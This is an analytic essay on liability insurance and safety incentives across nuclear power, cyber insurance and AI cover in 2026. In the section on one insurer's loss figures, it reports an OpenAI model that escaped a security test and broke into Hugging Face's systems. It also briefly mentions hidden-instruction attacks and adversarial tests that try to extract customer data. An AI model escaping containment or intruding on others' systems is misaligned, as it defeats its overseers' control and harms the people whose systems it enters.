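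Figures like these may not reveal a serious fault. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the damage in time.

INPO may have contributed to the improvement, but the NRC was reforming the industry at the same time. After Three Mile Island it required better control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at every plant. INPO and the new rules both covered all American reactors, so researchers have no group of plants that was subject to only one of them.

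Owners also had a simpler reason to avoid accidents, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. On the assumptions above, the 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day, nearly as much as ANI charges a single-reactor site for a year. A month's outage costs almost $29 million in lost sales, before any repairs. Many of the measures that prevent accidents, such as good maintenance, also prevent outages, and might have paid for themselves even without an insurer or INPO.

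For decades, though, many owners did not bear the full cost of an outage. State regulators set their prices, and utilities could often charge customers for replacement power. From the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies whose income depended on the power they sold. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would save money at the expense of safety.

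Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not. Safety improved after the sales, and the plants generated more electricity. The NRC, ANI, NEIL and INPO covered both groups, so their general influence cannot explain the difference. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman argues that managers in a competitive market have a financial interest in avoiding safety incidents, and that this explains the difference.

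The economists Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai reworked the analysis in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*. After correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. A result that depends so heavily on two years is weak evidence that the sales made reactors safer, but there is no sign in either analysis that the sales made them more dangerous.

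The sales came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s and early 1990s. Insurance alone does not explain it well either, because owners had been insured for two decades before Three Mile Island. Federal rules, peer inspection and the fear of another accident all began or intensified in 1979, and probably reinforced one another. INPO had more influence because a regulator could close plants, and the NRC could leave some of the job of improving management to people who knew how to run a reactor. Observers such as Rees found INPO very effective, but nobody has been able to measure how much of the improvement it produced.

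### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson object that it lets reactor owners avoid the full cost of a disaster by capping their liability. Heyes (2002), in *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, argues that private investors generally choose good projects if they bear all the consequences of their decisions. Investors who bear only some of the consequences may build plants that are not worth the risk. Nuclear companies pay nothing for the protection they get above the cap.

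As with the two chemical companies, the effect depends on how rich the owner is. The Act is a large improvement for the victims of an owner with $1 billion. An owner with $25 billion could have paid for the whole $20 billion accident, but under Price-Anderson it owes only $165.9 million for its one reactor, so it loses most of the incentive that liability would otherwise create. A company with 20 reactors has a stronger incentive, because it would owe about $3.3 billion whichever of the 95 reactors failed.

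Trout defends caps partly by arguing that a company's assets limit its liability anyway, so a cap well above those assets, together with compulsory insurance, can only help. This argument supports a $16.3 billion fund well, but it gives little support for dividing the bill equally among all reactors, because the company that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than the others. Trout also argues that premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive. ANI has never offered more than $500 million per site, which suggests that unlimited cover might not be available at any price.

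Free-market critics would accept that consequence. AIER (2026), a paper from the American Institute for Economic Research, proposes leaving insurance and safety to the market, and blames federal standards for costly overdesign. If nobody will insure a reactor, perhaps it should not run. But reactor owners already buy all the private cover available, so repealing the Act would not by itself produce an insurer willing to risk $20 billion on its own inspections. Plants might close, or they might keep running under owners who could not pay for an accident.

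Newer and smaller reactors would face lighter insurance requirements than today's. Those below 100 megawatts do not have to join the retrospective premium scheme. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors, the size of a design by the American company NuScale, could operate with a single policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. Under the Act, the plant's owner and the owners of other plants would have no financial stake in the safety of each other's reactors.

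### Confidential ratings

INPO does not publish its plant ratings or inspection reports. Its defenders say that staff speak more freely when their mistakes will not end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and that companies share more of what they learn. This is plausible, since the directors' insurance customer who sent back safety recommendations also feared creating a record.

But people who live near a plant cannot find out that INPO has rated it poorly, and have to trust the utilities to act on the rating. For several years, people near Peach Bottom would have been wrong to trust them. The NRC's published assessments give residents some information, but 90 of 95 reactors are in the top category, so the assessments do little to distinguish an excellent plant from an adequate one.

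Secrecy also makes it hard to test whether INPO works. If the ratings were public, researchers could check whether plants with poor ratings later had more emergency shutdowns, and whether they improved faster than similar plants that had narrowly avoided a poor rating. INPO could allow these studies without identifying individual workers, or could release ratings after a ten-year delay.

### Fukushima

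Japan's liability law was in some respects much tougher than America's. It made the owner of a nuclear plant strictly liable for accidents, without limit, and required the owner to carry insurance. These rules did not lead the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) to protect its Fukushima Daiichi plant against a large tsunami. In 2008 the company calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres could reach the site, far above the height the plant was designed for. TEPCO asked for further study and did not raise its defences. On 11 March 2011 a wave of about 14 metres flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

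The Fukushima accident has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service. Arceneaux and colleagues put Japan's compulsory cover at about $1.1 billion at 2019 exchange rates, or just over 1% of that. Private liability policies also excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, which the government insured for a fee, so private insurers stood to lose no money if the seawall was too low. TEPCO, the plant's operator, could not pay the damages from its own assets, and the government had to provide the money to keep it in business.

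Fukushima is therefore strong evidence that unlimited liability is not enough when a company cannot pay, as Shavell's model would predict, and that compulsory insurance does little if the limit is low and the policy excludes the main hazard. It is weaker evidence against the American system, because Japanese plant owners did not owe retrospective premiums for each other's accidents and had no inspection body with INPO's influence.

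Weak financial incentives may not have been the main problem, however, since TEPCO had a strong financial reason to avoid losing the plant whatever the liability rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" in Japanese nuclear governance before the accident, in which people followed formal procedures while avoiding knowledge that would have been uncomfortable to act on. An insurer's discount or greater liability may have little effect on managers who have persuaded themselves that an accident will not happen.

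The American system might also struggle with a disaster of this size. If three reactors at one site released radiation, the owners would owe retrospective premiums for each, which would raise the cap to $47.8 billion, about half the cost of Fukushima. That accident unsettled ANI's members enough for one to leave the pool, but ANI did not change its premiums. American plants did add new safety measures under the NRC's guidance.

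## Insuring software risks that keep changing: the record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers cover software that changes every few weeks, whereas most of the reactors that American nuclear insurers cover are decades old. Criminals also look for a way around each new software defence. A cyber policy pays a company's costs after an attack, and often compensates customers whose data the company lost. Insurers have sold such policies since the late 1990s, which makes them the longest trial of insurance as a way to make software safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff conclude that the trial mostly failed and that AI insurance will probably fail for similar reasons.

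### From website liability to a separate market

The first policies covered "Internet Security Liability", according to Wolff's history of the market, *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022). In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts to companies that replaced an insecure version of Windows with a more secure version of Linux. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* compares three early policies, all of which excluded losses if the customer had not taken reasonable steps to maintain and upgrade its security. Insurers also refused to pay customers who had not backed up their files.

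A disclosure law did more to create the market than these hopes did. In 2002 California became the first American state to require companies to report thefts of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, found that breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach.

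In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to learn from claims which precautions worked, and to reward customers who took them. Insurers could also revise their policies every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

The cyber insurance market grew. American companies paid $3.1 billion in premiums in 2019, up by half from 2016, and 45% of organisations had some cover by 2022, according to *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* (Talesh, 2025). *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) puts the American market at $16.6 billion.

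### The order to end silent cover

Many companies without a cyber policy hoped their other policies would cover cyber losses. A property policy written for fires and floods might neither include nor exclude damage by malicious code. Insurers call this silent cover. After the NotPetya malware spread around the world in 2017, one insurer refused a claim under a property policy, arguing that the attack was an act of war. Silent cover is bad for insurers' accounts and also for safety, because an insurer that has not priced a risk has little reason to ask how a customer controls it.

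On 4 July 2019 Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses. Lloyd's (2019) defined cyber losses to include those from accidents, such as lost data, as well as attacks. The order applied first to property policies starting on or after 1 January 2020, including those on yachts, fine art and livestock. Liability policies and reinsurance followed, and insurers completed the last stage in July 2021, according to Lloyd's (2022).

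Lloyd's let each insurer choose between covering and excluding cyber losses. The Lloyd's Market Association (2019) warned that an insurer that excluded them could lose customers to competitors outside Lloyd's whose policies did not mention cyber losses. Even so, the industry has generally removed these losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them. Some insurers are now excluding AI in much the same way.

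Separate cyber policies let insurers concentrate their expertise but expose them to correlated losses, in which one cause harms many customers at once. A flaw in Windows or a failure at Amazon's cloud service could affect customers everywhere, whereas a hurricane damages one region. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks, warning that the losses could greatly exceed what the market could absorb (Insurance Journal). These exclusions protect insurers from bankruptcy but leave them with no financial stake in preventing the worst attacks. Insurers have also asked governments for a backstop, a promise to pay for losses above what private cover can bear.

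### Questionnaires, brokers and small discounts

Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint is that most insurers base a company's premium on its revenue and industry instead of its security. In effect, these insurers charge the flat premium in the chemical plant example.

The best evidence comes from Woods and Moore's *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, a 2019 survey of earlier research that added interviews with nine underwriters at Lloyd's. In one of the studies they reviewed, researchers read 235 documents that insurers had filed with American regulators and found that 45% of the pricing formulas left out security entirely. Some insurers gave discounts, but these were usually small and based on a general impression of the customer. One underwriter said that keeping good logs would not earn a customer even 10% off.

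If a company pays $100,000 a year for cover, a 10% discount for installing a $300,000 security system would save it $10,000 a year. The main reason to buy the system would be the losses it prevents, so the discount mostly rewards companies that would have bought it anyway. Woods and Moore compare the idea that discounts encourage companies to invest in security to the idea that cheap cinema tickets for students encourage people to go to university.

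Cyber insurers also know little about what they cover. They mostly send questionnaires, whereas NEIL sends its own staff to evaluate nuclear plants. A company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data, even if it does so badly. A study of 44 application forms found that they collected only very basic information about customers' technology. Large customers often skipped the form and took questions from several underwriters on a conference call, where some questions went unanswered.

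Competition helps explain why insurers do not ask for more. By 2022 about 150 groups of insurers sold cyber cover in the United States, whereas American Nuclear Insurers has no rivals. Brokers, who find insurance for companies, steer customers towards the insurers with the least demanding applications. They usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broader cover than by getting a lower price in return for stricter conditions.

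The payment card industry avoided this race to the bottom by agreeing on one security standard. A shop that rejects it cannot take card payments. Woods and Moore think insurers would probably break competition law if they did the same. The card standard has problems too, because after a major theft investigators nearly always find that the shop was not complying.

The strict conditions of the early policies had also become rare. One insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System, a hospital group, alleging that its hospitals had used factory default settings and software too old to receive security updates, despite saying otherwise in their application. Many in the industry thought the hospitals should have negotiated such conditions out of the contract. Aircraft owners, by contrast, generally accept that they can lose their cover if they lend a plane to an unapproved pilot.

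### The missing investigation reports

Anaesthetists made their work safer partly by reading insurers' files on past accidents. Cyber insurers have plenty of claims, but their files often lack the most useful part, the investigators' written findings about the attack. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that insurers "virtually never" receive these findings.

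After a cyberattack, a lawyer often takes charge and hires the investigators, because courts may then let the company keep their findings out of a lawsuit. The lawyer may tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tells them not to write a final report. Insurers usually hear about the findings by phone. One broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs.

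Insurers accept this partly because they would have to pay if a report helped someone win a lawsuit against their customer. They also fear losing business, and some would not know how to use a report. This comes close to Trout's worst case, in which insurance reduces liability but not harm. The practice may not even save much money, since most attacks never lead to a lawsuit.

The secrecy also makes it harder to learn which precautions work. An insurer may know that a customer lost $2 million to an attack without knowing whether the customer's firewall failed or an employee switched it off. The investigators have little reason to object, because they depend on a small number of law firms for work. Insurers have some power to change this. In one case, a foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report, and the company handed it over.

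### What changed after ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment to release them. Insurance claims for these attacks rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, as Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Insurers now had a reason to turn away careless customers, who had fewer other insurers to choose from.

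Daniel Woods had been sceptical in the survey with Moore, but in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* he argues that ransomware made room for insurers who could price risk accurately and push customers towards better security. He says it "shattered" a market in which brokers had favoured the least demanding insurers.

Insurers' best-known demand is for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard in the 2010s. That date is hard to reconcile with Woods and Moore's finding that insurers still asked for very little in 2019. Many insurers now require multi-factor authentication, but some companies would have adopted it anyway as attacks increased.

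Multi-factor authentication itself works well. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied Microsoft business accounts that showed suspicious activity. Accounts that used it were significantly more secure, and dedicated apps worked better than codes sent by text message. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes one of these apps, but their finding supports the insurers' choice of precaution. The finding is weaker evidence that the insurers' demand reduced losses, because the study counted break-ins to accounts and did not compare insured companies with uninsured ones. A company can also tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication but forget to protect some of its old accounts.

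Renewal dates could provide a better test. Suppose an insurer began requiring multi-factor authentication in January 2021. Customers who renewed that month had to comply 11 months before those who renewed in December, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. If the requirement worked, the January group should have had fewer successful attacks during those 11 months.

Researchers who have directly studied insurers' efforts to improve security are mostly unimpressed. In 2023, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods called the evidence that insurers improve security "quite limited". Talesh concludes that insurers' risk management services make customers look responsible without making their data much safer. His evidence comes from interviews, observation and industry documents, which are better for learning what insurers offer than for measuring how many attacks their services prevent.

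Insurance may encourage ransomware. Wolff argues that insurers have made paying ransoms normal, which keeps the crime profitable. If a company could either pay $1 million to recover its files or lose $3 million in sales while it rebuilds them, an insurer that covers both will usually prefer to pay the ransom. The money helps criminals attack someone else, who probably has a different insurer or none.

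### What one insurer paid for in 2026

The most recent loss figures come from an insurer, Resilience, whose customers have average annual revenue of about $2 billion. In the first half of 2026 it traced 85.3% of its losses to a person believing a fraudulent voice, message or request, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (2026). Two years earlier the share was 17.7%. Extortion made up 73% of losses but only 5.8% of claims, so the average extortion claim cost about 44 times as much as the average claim of any other kind. (The two large shares overlap because a criminal can trick an employee in order to extort the company.)

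These figures do not show that Resilience's customers became safer. Losses from known software flaws fell from 25% of the total in late 2024 to 7% in early 2026, which could mean that customers were installing updates sooner or that other losses grew. Losses that began with a supplier fell from 81.5% to 2.3% in two years, which Resilience attributes to the absence of any event as large as those at Change Healthcare and CDK Global, not to a smaller risk. The average claim fell to about $470,000, but Resilience warns that a few severe attacks could reverse this. The figures also do not include uninsured companies for comparison.

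Resilience could not attribute any of these losses to AI-specific methods, such as tricking a company's AI model with hidden instructions or misusing an AI agent. AI may still have contributed to some of them. If a criminal used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice, the loss would appear in the figures as ordinary fraud, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that victims may never learn whether attackers used AI to help write the malicious software that hit them.

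Resilience expects such claims to start appearing. It cites a ransomware operation that ran from start to finish without a human operator, and an OpenAI model that escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Attackers are also getting faster. They now begin exploiting a typical flaw about seven days before a fix is available, according to the security firm Mandiant. An insurer that asks once a year how quickly a customer installs updates will learn little about its exposure to such attacks.

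### Would compulsory reporting help?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI risks to be even harder to insure well than cyber risks. Companies seldom have to disclose harm caused by AI, and experts disagree about how to prevent it. Most businesses rely on models from a few developers, so one fault could produce claims from many customers at once. AI harms are more often accidental than cyber losses are, which might make them easier to predict, but the technology changes so quickly that past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study.

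Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make companies report AI harms, and to require audits and tests before harm occurs. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and Schwarcz and Wolff expected reporting to begin in 2026. They think reporting could have started 20 years earlier if officials had not waited for insurers to collect the data.

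Insurers would learn from compulsory reports how often different cyberattacks happen and what they cost. The early history of the market supports this point. Insurers began by covering data breaches largely because state laws made companies report them, while companies could keep ransomware and other attacks secret.

Reports would be less useful for learning which precautions work. Suppose 1,000 companies out of 10,000 report an attack, and 600 of them used multi-factor authentication. If 6,000 of the 10,000 used it, companies with and without it were attacked at the same rate, 10%, and there is no sign that it helps. If 9,000 used it, companies without it were attacked at six times the rate of those with it. The reports alone would not show which case is true, and a database of AI incidents would have the same weakness. Insurers could supply the total number of companies using each precaution,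 because they ask all their customers about precautions, including those that are never attacked. But this would work only if the customers answered accurately.

Reports would also need to include what investigators found. Lawyers already limit what they tell many government agencies, although a state insurance regulator who could revoke companies' licences usually got the information. In their 2023 article, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods proposed protecting investigators' work from use in lawsuits, whether or not a lawyer had hired them, while requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. This would remove much of the reason to avoid writing reports, though victims' lawyers would lose some useful evidence.

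Reporting would do little about the other objections. Insurers would still compete for customers who dislike inspections, and one failure could still affect thousands of policies. Woods and Moore suggest minimum standards for assessing risk, which would stop brokers from rewarding the least demanding insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff rely on audits and tests instead, but they admit that regulators would find it about as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require.

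## How AI risks are insured and excluded in 2026

Insurers are dealing with AI much as they dealt with cyberattacks, by removing it from ordinary business policies and selling separate cover for it. So far they have secured the right to exclude AI more often than they have actually excluded it. The separate cover is expensive and scarce. But some of the companies that sell it test their customers' AI systems, and they should learn more from those tests than most cyber insurers learn from the questionnaires they rely on.

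### Three forms that remove generative AI

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or harm someone's reputation. Many insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its definition of generative AI includes both chatbots that answer questions and agents that carry out tasks. The table combines the National Law Review's descriptions of the exclusions with examples based on the hardware retailer whose AI assistant gives advice on home repairs.

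| Form | What it removes | A claim the retailer would have to pay itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) | A shopper is hurt after following the assistant's advice about a gas boiler |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | The assistant wrongly tells shoppers that a local plumber is a fraud |
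| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products sold and work completed | A heater controlled by generative AI starts a fire in a customer's home |

Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a business could lose its cover under this wording merely because someone alleged that AI was involved.

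By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Many of these filings come from the same companies, because insurers file separately in each state. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April.

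An approved exclusion takes effect only when the insurer adds it to a customer's policy, usually at renewal. AIG has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in Hindustan Times, quotes an AIG spokesman as saying the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout of AI exclusions "limited". Professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in services such as law or accountancy, may have changed faster. The broker Willis found that during 2025 insurers in that market moved from saying nothing about AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it entirely.

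Brokers may slow the exclusions. Marsh, the largest, has told leading insurers that it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs excludes AI. This may help businesses keep their cover, but it could also discourage insurers from making demands about safety, as brokers' actions did in the cyber market.

CSIS illustrates the insurers' retreat with a chart that compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The chart comes from an October 2025 report by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which adapted it from work the broker Aon published in 2023. It therefore provides little evidence of a retreat that began later. It also makes the gaps look larger than they are, because a business needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss.

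### Cover that nobody priced

The retailer's policy may well cover the injured shopper until its insurer adds an exclusion, even if neither side thought about AI when they signed it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent cover of this kind. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), published the report.

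The estimate, from an Aon fact sheet, is probably an informed guess. The report itself warns that many insurers do not know how exposed they are to AI because they have not asked their customers about it. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that most answers were based on opinion instead of data.

AIUC sells the specialised cover that would replace silent cover, and Aon's staff helped write the report. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the report's warnings are overstated for this reason. Researchers from universities, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI also co-wrote the report, although not all of them endorsed every claim. Whatever the exact share, most AI cover is probably silent, since most policies predate the technology and few yet exclude it.

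As with silent cyber cover, insurers have little reason to check how customers use AI. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in a Deloitte survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may therefore be overconfident, though the two surveys covered different businesses. Customers may be overconfident too. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large firms that the Geneva Association surveyed believed their insurance already covered generative AI, and some may learn at their next renewal that it does not.

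An exclusion could make a solvent retailer more careful, because the retailer would have to pay the whole loss itself. If a retailer cannot pay, the exclusion would mainly leave the injured shopper without compensation.

### What insurers sell, and what they test

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI errors since 2018 and now offers limits of up to $50 million. It agrees a level of accuracy with the customer and pays if the model falls below it, whether or not anyone sues. For example, if a lender's mortgage-screening tool misjudged 2% of applications in testing, the policy might pay once the error rate passed 4%. Munich Re's experts examine the model first and base the price on its error rate, so a more accurate model should cost less to insure. This kind of cover works well for frequent mistakes that both sides can count, but a low average error rate is weak evidence about the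 risk of rare disasters.

Armilla, backed by two groups of Lloyd's insurers, covers up to $25 million of legal costs and damages when a model underperforms, including when it hallucinates (presents false statements as fact). In January 2026, Testudo began selling cover against lawsuits to medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI. It also compiles data on AI lawsuits, the number of which grew by 137% in the United States between 2024 and 2025. This data is useful for pricing legal costs but may be a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, since many of the lawsuits concern copyright.

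Larger insurers have added AI to existing policies. CFC did so across seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters now ask customers how they govern AI. AXA XL's extension covers companies that build or deploy their own generative models, but may not cover a business that only uses ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law warns that some AI policies cover only a named model used for its stated purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out almost every large language model if read strictly.

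AIUC goes furthest in tying insurance to safety tests. It writes a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which it revises every quarter, and offers cover of up to $50 million. Agents must reach set scores in tests that evaluators also repeat every quarter. AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the AI evaluation group METR. The company raised $15 million from investors including the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025).

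AIUC-1 is more specific than most of its competitors. It requires particular safeguards against hallucinations, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources. ISO 42001, an AI management standard from a different ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, does not mention hallucinations. It requires companies only to define and document how they check their systems. AIUC made this comparison in its own report, where it discloses the conflict of interest and acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome to follow.

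Trout and colleagues also propose a formula for turning test results into a price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, probability is the chance that one use of the agent leads to a claim, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's safeguards, the industry and the chance that many customers will claim at once.

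If a phone company's AI agent handles a million calls a year, with one claim per 100,000 calls and an average claim of $20,000, the expected annual loss is $200,000. Multiplying this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the industry and 1.25 for shared risk gives $300,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $333,000. A better filter that halved the chance of a claim would cut the premium by about $167,000 a year, a much stronger incentive than the small discounts cyber insurers have offered.

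The probability of a claim is hard to estimate. An agent that fails 2% of tests designed to trick it will not cause a claim on 2% of ordinary calls. Insurers need claims data to learn how the test failure rate relates to the claim rate, and they have hardly any. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, suggests looking closely at what an agent has permission to do. A model that drafts emails for an employee to approve is much less risky than the same model with control of a company's bank account. An insurer can check those permissions without a long record of past losses.

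### From certification to cover: ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs makes software that other companies use to build voice agents, which answer customers' questions, sell products and schedule appointments. The company says businesses have deployed more than three million of these agents.

On 11 February, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that certifying its voice agents under AIUC-1 had given it access to an AIUC-backed insurance policy for them. According to the company, evaluators ran 5,835 tests across 14 categories of risk. In an adversarial test, the evaluator tries to make the agent misbehave, for example by persuading it to reveal another customer's details. ElevenLabs must pass quarterly tests to stay certified.

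That is far more scrutiny than a questionnaire provides, but an agent that passes could still fail many times in use. An agent that passed all of 5,835 randomly chosen tests could still have a true failure rate on such tests as high as about one in 1,900. At that rate, three million agents each handling one equally difficult conversation a day would fail about 1,500 times daily. Real callers are mostly easier to deal with than testers, so the actual rate should be lower. But each risk category had only about 417 tests on average, and a perfect score on those would rule out only failure rates above roughly one in 140.

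ElevenLabs may value the certificate more for winning customers than for cheaper insurance. The company emphasises trust in its announcement, and Kvist has compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a security certificate that many corporate buyers expect from software suppliers. If buyers start to insist on AIUC-1, they could influence safety more than the insurer does.

AIUC could lose business by failing too many applicants, but it could also lose money by insuring agents that cause many claims. The second risk should make it strict, but it has backing from the Lloyd's market, so other insurers may bear much of the cost if AIUC certifies agents carelessly.

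### Whether losses have fallen

There is no good evidence yet that AI insurance has reduced losses. AIUC's report estimates that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while AI use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. AIUC warns that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions, and suggests that users may simply have learned where AI works reliably.

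Insurance can hardly explain the decline, because AIUC launched publicly only in July 2025 and ElevenLabs got its policy after the period ended. The total number of incidents still quadrupled, and according to the report, the worst incidents are becoming more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to compensate a passenger, while by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

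The report's optimistic case relies heavily on evidence from older industries. It cites a tenfold fall in deaths from anaesthesia and says many people regard insurers' pooled claims data as a major cause. The anaesthesia record does not support a conclusion that strong.

AIUC could provide better evidence by publishing how many claims its certified agents cause per million conversations, along with their test scores. If agents with higher scores caused fewer claims in similar jobs, insurers would at least know that the tests measured something useful. They would still need to find out whether certification made the agents safer or attracted companies that were already careful.

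### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for judging whether insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association applied them to generative AI:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The Geneva Association's concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Failures may be systematic and hard to foresee |
| **Maximum possible loss** | No single event it cannot afford | A fault could cause massive disruption |
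| **Average loss** | Typical claims it can afford and predict | Fines and damage to reputations could be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate the odds | Data are scarce now, but should be sufficient in the medium term |
| **Information asymmetry** | To know roughly what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers will pay | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms |
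| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to satisfy buyers | Insurers may hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Policymakers may object to insuring harmful content |
| Legal permissibility | Clear and lawful terms | Laws on copyright, liability and AI keep changing |

Accounts differ on which three criteria AI fails outright. CSIS lists loss frequency among the three in its main findings but replaces it with average loss in its detailed discussion. The Geneva Association's own summary marks the three in bold, and its full report supports that selection because the association expects the shortage of data on loss frequency to ease. The association also says its ratings are subjective and open to debate.

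CSIS supports the point about average losses with costs ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. A wide range does not by itself make a risk uninsurable. Car insurers, for example, cover both scratched bumpers and fatal crashes. CSIS's examples also mix different kinds of risk. One is a $25 million fraud in which criminals used AI to impersonate executives of the engineering firm Arup. The loss did not come from Arup's own use of AI. Insurers could price fraud, copyright and faulty advice separately.

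Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of AI being uninsurable are exaggerated. Abraham also doubts that insurance makes firms much safer, so he is not arguing this to promote insurers as regulators. The market offers some support for their view. Munich Re limits what it will pay to protect itself from an enormous loss, and tests a model to learn what the customer knows about it. Cyber insurance became a large business despite similar objections.

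Their view is more persuasive for a company that uses AI to screen mortgages than for one that develops frontier models. The nine criteria also concern whether insurers can sell cover sustainably. An insurer could meet all of them by charging enough and capping its losses, without making any customer more careful.

### One model, thousands of claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses deploy, according to Trout and colleagues, so a serious fault in one of them could cause losses at many businesses at once.

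An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million loss in a given year, would pay an average of $100 million a year. If the losses are unrelated, it would need about $190 million to be 99.5% sure of paying every claim. If the only risk is instead a 1% annual chance of a fault in one AI model that all the customers use, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the fault occurs. To be as sure of paying every claim, it would need the full $10 billion, more than 50 times as much.

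Trout and colleagues think the most workable solution today is for insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure in the underlying model. This would protect them but could leave their customers with very little coverage. If the dangerous boiler advice came from a fault in the model the retailer rents, its insurer could refuse to pay, and the developer's liability cap would leave the retailer to pay nearly all of the $2 million. The insurer would also have less reason to encourage the retailer to choose a safer model.

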